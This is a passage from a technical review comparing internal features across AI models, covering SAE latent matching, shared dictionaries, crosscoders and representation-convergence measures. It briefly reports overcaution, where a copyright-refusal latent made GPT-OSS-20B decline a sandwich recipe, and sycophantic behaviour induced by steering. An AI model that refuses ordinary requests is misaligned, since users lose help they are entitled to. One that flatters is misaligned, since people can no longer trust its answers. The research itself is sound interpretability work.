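One measure, representational similarity analysis (RSA), tests whether the distances between all pairs of latents have a similar order in the two models. If, in both models, the latents for "king" and "queen" are close together and the latent for "banana" is far from them, this raises the score, regardless of the coordinates. The other measure, singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions, finds combinations of dimensions in one model that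 correlate with combinations in the other, and averages the correlations. A high SVCCA score means that a linear map could roughly align the two sets.

For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the researchers paired the same latents at random. The RSA score was only 0.195, but random pairing gave almost zero. The two sets of latents line up fairly well under a linear map, but the distances between latents agree much less across the models. Groups of latents with related meanings often scored well. For 24 latents about emotions in two Pythia models, SVCCA was 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairing. For latents about countries in two Gemma models, the difference from random pairing was not statistically significant.

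Lan and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of Pythia-70m with random weights. These had little in common with SAEs for the trained model, so the similarity does not come just from patterns in the text. But two SAEs trained with different seeds on the same trained model had an average SVCCA score of only 0.376 at matching layers, well below the 0.70 for two different Gemma models. The researchers think their SAEs were worse than a public set because they used only 100 million training tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the public set. Such a score evidently depends on the quality of the SAEs as well as on the models, so it cannot be used to measure how far apart two models are.

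### What filtering does to the conclusion

All these scores describe a selected group of latents. After the pairing, Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding. They kept a pair only if the two latents shared at least one of their top five tokens. In the main results they also removed cases where several latents had the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained. For Llama 3-8B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B, only 7% did, and their SVCCA score was 0.3.

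Filtering can change the score greatly. For two SAEs on a one-layer model, removing pairs that responded to full stops and padding raised the score from 0.73 to 0.94, while removing pairs for randomly chosen tokens had no effect. For one pair of layers in the Pythia models, removing latents that shared a partner raised the score from 0.03 to 0.35.

The latents are filtered because every latent is matched to a best partner, even if nothing in the other model corresponds to it, and these forced pairs can hide a real similarity among the rest. The filters do not use the directions that SVCCA and RSA compare, so they do not guarantee a high score. The random pairings use the same selected latents, so the selection alone can't explain the difference from chance.

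But filtering changes what a high score means. The score becomes evidence that *some* latents, which already resemble each other in what activates them, are also arranged similarly, rather than evidence that the two dictionaries are similar. In the same way, a linguist who compared English and Tagalog only in sentences where the actor is also the *ang*-phrase would correctly find that the two languages agree very well about subjects in those sentences, but would have left out the sentences that caused the dispute.

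The filters also favour particular kinds of latent. Requiring a common top token selects latents tied to specific words, and Wang and colleagues found that such simple latents match best anyway. Allowing only one partner per latent discards splits, so some of the removed pairs were probably real counterparts. The Gemma correlations are also unreliable for rare latents because they come from only 22,500 tokens, in which a latent that fires once per 10,000 tokens would fire about twice. The pairs that Lan and colleagues removed could reflect differences between the models or the SAEs, splits, or noise, and the scores aren't enough to tell which.

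### What has changed since 2024

Both between-model studies first appeared in October 2024, before Paulo and Belrose published their seed results. In the original preprint, Wang and colleagues reported an average of 0.74 for Pythia and Mamba, without a random dictionary for comparison. The version published at ICLR in 2025 added that comparison. Its main average is lower because it uses a different collection of text, and on the original collection the average is still 0.74. Their main conclusion therefore holds, and the random baseline makes it more convincing.

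Lan and colleagues changed their emphasis when they retitled their paper, originally called *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, and replaced "reveal" with "quantifying". In the 2025 version, they cite both Leask and colleagues and Paulo and Belrose. They claim only that models learn "weakly universal" features, which have similar functions but may be implemented differently in each model, and they acknowledge that SAEs do not capture these features consistently.

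The later work on seeds makes it harder to treat an unmatched latent as evidence that two models differ. It weakens the positive results less, because unstable SAEs should make matches harder to find. The close matches between Pythia and Mamba are therefore still good evidence that the two models share many simple latents. But neither between-model study measured whether matched latents have the same effect on the two models' outputs, the criterion that matters most for steering.

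Researchers can also train a single dictionary on several models at once, so they don't have to match separate ones, but the shared latents are then partly a product of the training method.

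## Training one dictionary for several models

Some English grammars, including Wells Egelsham's of 1780, declined English nouns through the cases of Latin. Oxford University Press (2016) reproduces a table from Egelsham's grammar on its blog. A grammarian can fill in such a table because every Latin case has some English equivalent. *Number and Case*, a reference page on Latin grammar, translates the dative with "to" or "for" and the ablative with "from", "by", "with", "in" or "at". The completed table therefore contains real information about English, but its rows come from Latin.

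A dictionary trained on several models at once describes all of them with the same set of latents. It can describe them well even if none of the models had exactly those units before. Researchers therefore have to ask how much of the sharing was already in the models and how much the training method imposed.

### Crosscoders and universal SAEs

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a shared dictionary called a crosscoder. They used it mainly on several layers of one model, but the same construction works for two models, A and B, that read the same text:

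f = ReLU(E_A x_A + E_B x_B + b)

x̂_A = D_A f + c_A

x̂_B = D_B f + c_B

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Both encoders contribute to a single list f of latent activations, and each model has its own decoder. A latent can therefore have a different direction in each model but only one activation per input. Lindsey and colleagues note that researchers could in theory get a similar result by clustering the latents of separate SAEs, and that crosscoders "bake in" this clustering during training.

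Training minimizes the two squared errors plus a penalty on active latents. For each latent, the penalty is its activation multiplied by the sum of the lengths of its two directions. If a latent has activation 1 and both directions have length 1, the penalty is 2, the same as for two separate latents, one per model. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one long vector, it would be √2 ≈ 1.41, so a merged latent would have a lower penalty than two separate ones. Lindsey and colleagues use the sum, and suggest the alternative only for work in which layer-specific or model-specific features don't matter.

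Even with the sum, merging saves space in the dictionary. It is also hard to tell from a latent's directions whether both models use it. *fmxcoders*, a 2026 conference paper, examines crosscoders trained on several layers of one model. The latents' directions had similar lengths across layers, but on average only one or two layers drove each latent's activation. In a crosscoder for two models, a latent could similarly respond to A alone and only help predict B.

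In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained a universal SAE on three image models, giving each model its own encoder and decoder rather than using a joint encoder. At each training step, one model is chosen at random, and its encoder converts its activations on a batch of images into a code. All three decoders then reconstruct their own model's activations from that code. The learned latents represent concepts ranging from curves to animal haunches and the faces of crowds.

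Training rewards an encoder for whatever helps predict the other two models, and a feature that only one model has reduces only one of the three errors. Thasarathan and colleagues say that the method "imposes concept alignment". They also found shared latents that SAEs trained on a single model had missed. Joint training may have detected existing features, or produced combinations useful only for describing three models at once.

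### How SharedSAE works

In *SharedSAE* (September 2026), Ognev, Vasson and colleagues trained one dictionary of 32,768 latents for four language models from different developers: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Each model has its own encoder and decoder.

One model may have "1989" as a single token where another has "198" and "9". The researchers went through the four models' token sequences in parallel and, where the tokens differed, kept extending whichever piece of text was shortest until all four matched. They kept each model's activation at the last token of its piece. In 93% of cases, one token per model was enough. They collected 4 million aligned positions from English web text.

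For each position, the encoders compute activations for all the latents, and the sum of these activations across models determines which 128 latents to use. The typical size of the activations differs between models by a factor of about a thousand, so when the researchers tried adding them directly, Gemma had 93% of the influence on the choice. They therefore divide each model's vector of activations by its norm before adding.

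In a toy example, two models share three latents, only one of which can be active. Model A's activations are (4, 3, 0) and model B's are (60, 0, 80). Their sum is (64, 3, 80), so latent 3 is selected even though its activation in A is zero. Dividing each model's activations by their length, 5 for A and 100 for B, gives (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8). These add up to (1.4, 0.6, 0.8), so latent 1 is selected for both models, with its original activations of 4 in A and 60 in B.

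Each decoder must then reconstruct its own model's activation from that model's selected latents, and also from every other model's latents after a correction for size. Latent 500 in Llama must therefore carry information that Gemma's decoder can use as its own latent 500. In an earlier, smaller version of the experiment, the researchers tested how much this cross-reconstruction matters by measuring the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the average activation. Without cross-reconstruction, each decoder reconstructed activations from its own model's latents almost as well, but the fraction of variance that one model's latents explained in another fell from 0.602 to 0.042.

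On half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the latents for all four. This prepares each model to be used alone, so that a user can analyse Gemma without running the other three. It also makes the task harder, because the selected latents can differ between models when they are not chosen jointly. In the toy example, A alone would select latent 1 and B alone would select latent 3.

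### What the four models have in common

Ognev and colleagues compared SharedSAE with dedicated SAEs, one per model, and with earlier shared dictionaries, including SPARC and the universal SAE. SPARC also selects latents jointly, but it never trains a model to select them alone. The universal SAE does not select latents jointly, so only one column of each measure applies to it.

| Method | Variance explained, joint selection | Variance explained, each model alone | Correlation, joint selection | Correlation, each model alone |
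|---|---|---|---|---|
| SharedSAE | 0.799 | 0.803 | 0.901 | 0.785 |
| SPARC | 0.732 | 0.613 | 0.937 | 0.000 |
| Universal SAE | – | 0.760 | – | 0.000 |
| Dedicated SAEs, matched after training | – | 0.831 | – | 0.428 |

SharedSAE explains nearly as much variance as the dedicated SAEs, but this does not show that the models have features in common, because SharedSAE has as many parameters as four dedicated SAEs. Someone could number the latents of four unrelated SAEs from 1 to 32,768 and treat them as one dictionary without making any model's reconstruction worse.

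The researchers therefore also measured how evenly the models use each latent. If n₁ to n₄ are the numbers of tokens on which each model selects it alone, the measure is

(n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄)² / (n₁² + n₂² + n₃² + n₄²).

A latent that all four models select 100 times each scores 4. If one model selects a latent 300 times, another selects it 100 times, and the other two never select it, the latent scores (300 + 100)²/(300² + 100²) = 1.6. SharedSAE's latents scored 3.88, but randomly pairing latents of similar frequency gives 3.65. The measure mostly shows that the models use a latent about equally often, which they could do on completely different tokens.

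A token-by-token comparison is more convincing. When 128 latents were selected separately for each model, about 59 were common to all four, compared with about 3 expected by chance. These shared latents alone explained 72.5% of the variance.

### Why joint selection inflates the correlations

The correlations in the table measure whether a latent's activation rises and falls together in two models. Joint selection partly guarantees this, because a latent that isn't selected on a token is zero there in every model. Suppose a latent is selected on two tokens out of ten. Its activations on these tokens are 5 and 7 in model A, and 7 and 5 in model B. The latent is more active on the second token in model A and on the first in model B, but with the eight shared zeros the correlation is 0.93.

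When each model selected alone, the zeros no longer had to coincide, and SPARC's median fell from the highest to zero. The models still shared 49 of their 128 latents on a typical token. Joint selection used only about 7,600 of SPARC's latents. When selecting alone, Gemma used about the same number, while OLMo used more than 31,000. Within the jointly selected latents, activations correlated at 0.74 to 0.77 between Gemma and the other models. The median was zero because most of the latents that the other three models selected alone were outside this group, and the models had not been trained to agree on those.

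The correlations for SPARC and the universal SAE come from shorter training runs than SharedSAE's, so the comparison is somewhat uneven. Selecting alone is still the fairer test, because that is how people would use the dictionary.

SharedSAE's correlation of 0.785 is also partly a result of training. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that the method directly optimizes for agreement in both the choice of latents and their activations. When they matched two SAEs trained on Qwen3 with different seeds, the correlation was 0.770. Four different models can hardly be more alike than one model is to itself, so joint training probably explains the higher score. The differences between seeds suggest that many dictionaries fit each model about equally well, and joint training would select the ones that match across models.

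Training alone cannot produce the agreement, because the models are frozen and the researchers measured the correlations on new text. The activations of all four models must contain common information that the encoders can extract. Training determines how that information is divided into latents, much as the Latin table divides meanings that English speakers really do express.

Comparing the latents' directions provides a check that doesn't depend on which latents the models select. Ognev and colleagues used Lan and colleagues' two measures to test whether the latents used by all four models are arranged similarly in each model. SVCCA was 0.34, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs, and RSA was 0.31, compared with zero. These results support some common structure, but much less than the correlations suggest.

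The researchers also looked for latents specific to one model. They checked the most likely candidates without any selection step and found only 24 that responded in a single model, 21 of them in Gemma. The training method does little to reward latents for features that only one model has, so the low count doesn't show that the models have almost no features of their own.

### Descriptions, effects and new models

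Sharing a dictionary saves work because researchers need to describe each latent only once. Ognev and colleagues had a language model write descriptions from the texts that activate a latent most, and scored how clearly each description distinguished those texts from others. Only about 17% of descriptions passed a strict threshold of 0.9 in at least one model, but those that did had an average score of 0.85 across the models. Descriptions of the dedicated SAEs' latents also rarely passed, so the low rate is not specific to shared dictionaries.

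In another test, the researchers described each of 90 latents once per model, without looking at the other models' descriptions. All four descriptions named the same concept for 88 of the 90. However, the researchers had chosen most of these latents partly because their activations correlated well across models, so the result applies to the latents most likely to match.

Effects on the output are better evidence, because nothing in the training rewards latents for having the same effect. Ognev and colleagues steered all four models with 12 of the latents. At moderate strength, a latent for geological layers made all four write about geology, and latents for religion, war reporting and nutrition worked in three. Latents that detect particular tokens, such as the names of months, did not work at any strength. In a larger set of latents, the tokens that a latent made more likely overlapped between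 models by 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched latents. The researchers conclude that the models use the same latents in partly different ways.

The researchers can also attach a new model without changing the dictionary. They freeze the original models' encoders and decoders and train only an encoder and a decoder for the new model, which learns to use the latents that the original models select. As before, the new model selects the latents alone half of the time. When the researchers left out each of the four models in turn and attached it later, its new encoder and decoder explained 97 to 98% as much variance as its dedicated SAE, and its activations correlated with the other models' as well as if it had been included from the start. The method also worked for Hunyuan-1.8B, which comes from another developer, and for Qwen3.5-2B, which has a different architecture.

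This is stronger evidence than the results for the original four, because the new model had no influence on which latents the dictionary contains. It shows that the new model's activations contain the information needed to predict when those latents fire. But the new model gets its own encoder and directions, fitted to make those predictions, so the result doesn't show that the model itself uses the same categories. Similarly, a grammarian could probably extend a table that translates the ablative into English to cover French, but that wouldn't show that French nouns have an ablative.

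### One dense space with adapters

Kim and colleagues, who published their interface in August 2026, create the common space before they look for latents. Each model has one linear adapter into a 3,072-dimensional space and another back out, and all the models share small networks between the two. Kim and colleagues train these parts to reconstruct each model's activations, to predict one model's activations from another's, and to place activations for the same text close together. They then train an SAE on activations from four models, converted to the common space.

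Among the four original models, the overlap between two models' active latents (the number active in both, divided by the number active in either) was between 0.591 and 0.614. With 32 active latents per model, an overlap of 0.6 means that the two models share 24 of them. OLMo-2-7B was added after the interface was frozen, and its overlap with the others was 0.602 to 0.613, even though the SAE had not been trained on its activations. The overlap expected by chance is about 0.001.

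OLMo's lack of a gap is not very surprising, because Kim and colleagues had trained its adapter to map each text close to its average position across the other four models. An SAE given nearly the same vector will activate nearly the same latents, whichever model the vector came from. The overlap therefore shows that the adapters align the models well, but not that an SAE trained on OLMo's activations alone would learn these latents.

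The interface is still useful, since a refusal probe fitted on the four original models had an AUROC of 0.970 on OLMo without refitting. But the AUROC of a social bias probe fell from at least 0.956 to 0.853. The shared SAE was also less faithful than native ones. Replacing OLMo's activations with the shared SAE's reconstructions raised the prediction error by 0.398, compared with 0.128 for OLMo's own SAE.

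These results also apply only to models that passed the initial screening, in which Kim and colleagues rejected five of nine candidates, including Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-4B. SharedSAE includes a smaller Gemma 3 model, which suggests that models can share a dictionary even if a direct linear map between them works poorly. But the two studies used different models and layers, so this comparison is inconclusive. Ognev and colleagues found that, for all twelve ordered pairs of their four models, the shared latents predicted one model's activations from the other's better than a linear map did.

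### Reserving room for differences

For safety work, features that a new model does not share with older ones may matter more than shared ones. After training a crosscoder, researchers usually look for these differences by comparing the lengths of a latent's two directions. If the direction has length 0.9 in model A and 0.1 in model B, A's share of the total length is 0.9, and the latent counts as mostly A's.

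Crosscoders tend to learn shared latents, because a latent that reduces the error for both models improves the training objective more than one that reduces it for only one. They learn few exclusive latents, and Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that these tend to fire often and on unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, February 2026) addresses this with the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which reserves 5% of its 131,072 latents for each model in advance and leaves the other 90% shared. Each model's reconstruction uses only its own latents and the shared ones. A latent reserved for model A has no direction in model B, so training does not push it to be useful for B.

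The study compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations from web text and chats. One of the latents reserved for Qwen was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer when asked about Tiananmen Square, but steering towards this latent produced propaganda-like text, and steering away from it produced a more truthful answer. One of the latents reserved for Llama was for American exceptionalism, and steering with it turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority. A standard crosscoder found only one broad latent of this kind, for Chinese Communist Party alignment, and it was less exclusive to Qwen.

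A latent in the reserved part is exclusive by construction, so Jiralerspong and Bricken needed a test that didn't rely on the crosscoder. They separately fitted a linear map between the two models, used it to translate the latent's direction, and steered both models on open prompts such as "Tell me something". A language model then rated how similar the effects were, from 1 to 5, and they subtracted the rating from 6 to get an exclusivity score. Both latents scored 5, the maximum. On 30 further prompts, each latent strongly affected its own model and had almost no effect on the other. When the researchers steered on questions about other countries, the models still brought up China or the United States, so the latents do not simply represent propaganda or national pride in general.

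This is good evidence that the latents control something specific in their own models, but weaker evidence that the other model lacks a counterpart. A map fitted to reduce the average error on ordinary text might translate a rarely used direction badly. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore claim only that they found no direct linear equivalent in Llama of Qwen's direction for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Llama may well have the concept.

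They also tested the shared latents with a steering direction for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) found in Llama with other methods. They rebuilt this direction in Qwen from the ten shared latents closest to it, and Qwen became sycophantic in a very similar way. Since the direction did not come from the crosscoder, the result suggests that at least some shared latents have similar effects in both models.

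To use a fixed partition, researchers have to assume they know roughly how much two models differ, and that both have about equally many features of their own. If reserving 5% is too much, the spare latents will still represent something. Both models' reserved latents might then represent the same shared feature, which would look like two differences. In tests on artificial data with known features, the method found more of the exclusive features than a standard crosscoder did, but usually also mislabelled more latents as exclusive. If 5% is too little, the method may miss real differences. With 1% or 3%, the researchers still found the two main latents but lost some narrower ones, such as those about particular Chinese political positions.

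Results also vary with the training seed. The latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in every training run, while the one for American exceptionalism appeared in most but not all. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that most latents in the reserved parts do not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend the method only as a first screening. They did, however, find an unexpected latent for refusing on copyright grounds in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and steering with it made the model decline to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

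The partition also requires every latent to be either shared or exclusive. Neither label fits SharedSAE's nutrition latent well, because it steered three of the four models.

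## Measuring whether whole representation spaces converge

Matching latents and training shared dictionaries both depend on how an SAE divides a model's activations. Researchers can avoid this dependence by comparing the overall arrangement of activations instead of latents. They give two models the same inputs and check whether inputs that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other. For example, "A dog barked" might be near "The puppy growled" and far from "Interest rates fell" in both models, even if the models' coordinates are unrelated.

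*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of comparison to argue that AI models are converging. Among 78 image models, those that did well on many tasks arranged images more similarly to one another than weaker models did. Huh and colleagues then took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, gave the captions to language models and the pictures to image models, and compared the two arrangements. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the image models' arrangement of the pictures.

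The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues, holds that images and texts both reflect one reality, and that increasingly capable models approach the same statistical model of it. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Huh and colleagues suggest that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so fewer are available to models trained on more tasks. This is similar to the view that grammars resemble each other because speakers everywhere have similar tasks. Huh and colleagues also note that convergence is limited because different senses carry different information. Touch, for instance, conveys shape but not colour.

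### Two measures of similarity

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the pairs of inputs at once. Let X be a table with one row for each of n inputs, containing one model's activations, and let Y be the same for the other model. Researchers first subtract each column's average. Then, within each model, they take the dot product of every pair of rows, which gives an n × n table of similarities. CKA is the cosine between these two tables, treated as long lists of numbers. It can also be written as

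CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖…‖² is the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets of dot products are proportional. Rotating a model's activation space doesn't change the dot products, and the models can have different widths because both tables are n × n.

Mutual nearest neighbours is a simpler measure. For each input, researchers list the k other inputs closest to it in each model and calculate the fraction of inputs that the two lists share. If k is 10 and three inputs are on both lists, the fraction is 0.3. The score is the average over all inputs. It depends only on which inputs are neighbours, not how far away they are.

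### Why unrelated models score above zero

Two unrelated models will still have some neighbours in common by chance. Model A's list of neighbours for an input contains k of the n − 1 other inputs. If model B's list is unrelated to A's, each of its k entries has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being on A's list. The expected number of common entries is k × k/(n − 1), and dividing by k gives an expected score of k/(n − 1). With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.01, however wide the models are.

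The chance level of CKA does depend on width, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show. To see how much, suppose that two models of width d have completely independent activations, and that every coordinate is random with mean 0 and variance 1. Then:

- XᵀY has d² entries. Each is a sum of n random products, so its expected square is n, and the numerator of CKA is about d²n.
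- XᵀX has d entries on its diagonal, each about n, which contribute dn² to the sum of squares. Its roughly d² other entries contribute another d²n.
- YᵀY is about the same size as XᵀX, so the denominator is about dn² + d²n.

CKA is therefore about d²n / (dn² + d²n) = d/(n + d). With 10,000 inputs, that is 0.09 for models of width 1,000 and 0.29 for models of width 4,000. With 1,024 inputs, it is 0.80 at width 4,000. These figures are illustrative and can't be used as a correction for real models, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. This has the same effect as a smaller width and usually lowers the baseline.

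*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models on reasoning problems and found them more alike on problems that most of them failed (CKA 0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). But each group had only a little over 200 problems, and the models' widths are in the thousands. Independent random activations of width 3,000 would give a CKA of 0.94 on 200 inputs, so the raw scores don't show how similar the models are. The neighbour scores are better evidence because their chance level was only about 0.025, and they also were higher on the failed problems (0.645) than on the solved ones (0.584).

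Depth also inflates the scores. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 layer pairs, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores will be higher than a typical one. In simulations with unrelated random data, Gröger and colleagues found that the highest CKA rose with the number of layers. Larger language models are usually both wider and deeper than smaller ones, so their raw scores can rise even if the models are no more alike.

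### What survives a permutation test

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by randomly shuffling model B's activations while keeping model A's in order, so that A's activation for "A dog barked" might be paired with B's for "Interest rates fell". The shuffle removes any relationship between the models but preserves the width and overall distribution of each model's activations. They apply the same shuffle to all of B's layers, compute the score for every pair of layers and again take the highest. They repeat this hundreds of times to find out what scores unrelated models would get. Lan and colleagues used the same idea when they compared their matched latents with random pairings.

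The threshold is the value that only 5% of the scores exceed, counting the real score among them. A real score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a higher one becomes

(score − threshold) / (1 − threshold).

For example, if the real CKA is 0.46 and the threshold is 0.40, the calibrated score is 0.06/0.60 = 0.10. A CKA of 1 stays at 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of language and image models, using Huh and colleagues' Wikipedia pictures. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the overall geometry, and they call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

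The calibration shows convincingly that much of the trend in CKA came from the models' size. A correlation of 0.45 is still compatible with a weaker trend, and Gröger and colleagues say only that they found little evidence of global convergence. Passing the test rules out that two models are unrelated, but they can pass it easily and still be very different.

### Neighbours, distances and finer detail

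Unlike mutual nearest neighbours, CKA includes distant pairs of inputs as well as close ones, and it depends on numerical similarities rather than just on which inputs are nearest to each other. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues separated these two differences. They needed a global measure that doesn't compare the distances themselves, so they used the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length, and counted the links that two models' trees shared. All 204 pairs of models scored above chance, and scores generally rose with model size, as mutual nearest-neighbour scores did.

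You and colleagues also made versions of both measures in which a common link counts for less if its length differs between the two models. In a moderately strict version, a link whose lengths differ by 10% counts for 0.39 instead of 1. The neighbour score fell to 39% of its original value and the tree score to 35%. In a version ten times stricter, both fell to about 6%. They acknowledge that some decline was inevitable, but the tendency of larger models to match more closely also weakened. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are connected, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances.

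The evidence about distances is strong, but the tree is less global than it sounds. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local. This probably helps explain why the tree scores and the neighbour scores correlated at 0.968.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Back into Plato's Cave*, that 1,024 pictures are too few to test fine detail. If only about ten of the pictures show cars, an image model and a language model will both list those pictures as neighbours of any car. With millions of pictures, the image model's nearest neighbours may be cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model's may be captions that name the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues kept k at 10 but increased the number of possible neighbours from 1,024 to 15 million, the score for one language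 model and one image model fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

The score stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues increased k, the number of neighbours, in proportion, to 1% of the pictures. The original evidence used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so it shows agreement about broad categories only. Pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with the larger collections, so the drop isn't simply a result of having more pictures. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones did not continue the earlier trend on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, as their agreement with image models had levelled off.

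In a November reply, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this levelling-off to the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often describe little of what is in the picture. Across 21 language models, the correlation between a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its agreement with an image model was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 when they had a model shorten the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. Agreement with the image model did not correlate significantly with ability in mathematics. These results are good evidence that the trend continues in newer models, but they come from 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours, so they don't answer the objection about fine detail.

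With good captions, separately trained language and image models scored about 0.3. For scale, pairs of models of the same kind scored about 0.5, and CLIP, a well-known model trained to match pictures with captions, scored lower than the separately trained language and image models.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a convergence result for models that learn from pairs of related inputs, such as two views of the same scene. Two such models learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their data describe the same world and their pairs relate the same states of that world. Language models mostly learn by predicting the next token instead, which may be why they align only partly with image models.

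The results are more encouraging when language models are compared with each other. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models captions for pictures from the same category and compared how each model ordered the distances between the captions. The correlations were between 0.94 and 0.98, even for models from different families.

### What shared neighbours imply about features

These measures compare models using a criterion that does not come from either model's own units, which meets one requirement suggested by the linguistic debate. But the results depend on the inputs, layers and k that researchers choose. The measures also reveal little about any particular feature.

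Suppose two prompts differ by 10 units in the direction that represents topic and by 1 unit in a perpendicular direction that represents harmfulness. The distance between them is √(10² + 1²) ≈ 10.05. In a second model that has no direction for harmfulness but is otherwise the same, the distance would be 10. Every prompt could have almost the same neighbours in both models, even though a probe could detect harmfulness in only one of them. Two models might also both have a clear direction for harmfulness but arrange topics differently, in which case a prompt would have few of the same neighbours in both.

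If CKA were exactly 1, the two models' dot products would be proportional, so one model's activations on those inputs would be a rotated and rescaled copy of the other's. Researchers could then move any linear probe between the models using the same rotation and rescaling. Real scores are well below 1 or hard to interpret, so researchers who want to move a probe have to fit a transfer map and test it on the property the probe detects. Even with a score of 1, SAEs trained on the two models might not have matching latents, because two SAEs can learn different latents from the same activations.

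Herbst and colleagues found that agreement between language and image models is concentrated in a small part of the space. They reproduced most of the agreement with about 100 dimensions, while the language models' activations had 1,536 to 5,120. A feature that lies mainly in the remaining dimensions would hardly affect the agreement score. Many safety-relevant features could be like this, since representing refusal or deception does little to help a model process pictures and captions.

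Information that is similar across models can also have little effect on what they do. Usama and Chang removed the part of each model's activations that best predicted whether its answer would be correct. Only 1.5 to 5.5% of the answers changed, depending on the method.

### Galton's problem

Many models may agree because they arrived at the same solution separately or because they inherited it from a common source. Anthropologists have known a version of this problem since the 1880s, when Francis Galton objected to Edward Tylor's comparison of customs across many societies. Galton said that some of the societies might have copied a custom from each other or inherited it from common ancestors, and so should not count as separate cases. Similarly, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian all usually put adjectives after nouns, but they are hardly three independent pieces of evidence about human language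 because they all descend from Latin.

Typologists have traditionally dealt with this by sampling widely separated languages, as Conalti's *Enduring patterns in the world's languages* explains. A newer approach is to use many languages and account for their relationships statistically. Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues did this in *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses* (2025) for 191 proposed universals, such as the claim that languages have a dual only if they have a plural. The data supported 174 of the universals when they treated all languages as independent, but 89 when they controlled for common descent and geographical proximity.

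They then used language family trees to test whether the properties in each universal had tended to change together over time. Sixty universals also passed this test. This is better evidence of convergence than a count of present-day languages, because related languages can share a pattern that arose only once.

AI models can be related in similar ways. Developers fine-tune new models from old ones, which is like descent. They also train models on the outputs of other models (distillation) and on much of the same web text, which is more like borrowing. The 204 model pairs that Gröger and colleagues and You and colleagues used are therefore far from independent. They contain only 12 language models, from three families, and one of these families, OpenLLaMA, is a reproduction of another, LLaMA. Koepke and colleagues' examples of stable agreement between models of the same kind include two sizes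 of OpenLLaMA.

### How much similarity do models inherit?

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small image models and pairs of small language models, varying the proportion of training examples that both models in a pair received. With few exceptions, CKA rose with this proportion. The two models in each pair had the same architecture, so differences in width cannot explain the trend.

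In another experiment, both models saw the same images, each of which contained a coloured shape and a digit, but the overlap between the labels they learned varied. One model might learn to name the shape and the other the digit, or both might learn to name the shape, digit and colour. The more the labels overlapped, the more similar the models became. This supports Huh and colleagues' idea that shared tasks make models alike, and shows that shared data is not the only cause. Li and colleagues caution that their models were too small to show how strong either effect is in today's largest models.

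There is also good evidence that distillation leaves lasting traces, though most of it concerns models' behavior rather than their activations. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how 18 models use software tools in customer-service tasks. They looked partly at optional steps, such as checking a reservation before cancelling it, because every successful model has to take the necessary steps. Models from the same family were 5.9 percentage points more similar than models from different families. In a controlled experiment, distillation made a model's use of tools more like its teacher's and less like another model's, so improvement at the tasks alone does not explain the change.

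These traces can survive further training. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) examines two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and twelve models that developers later built from them. The responses of all fourteen still tended to resemble R1's. But in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), the similarity between related models' outputs fell with each step of derivation, though even models two steps apart were still more alike than unrelated models.

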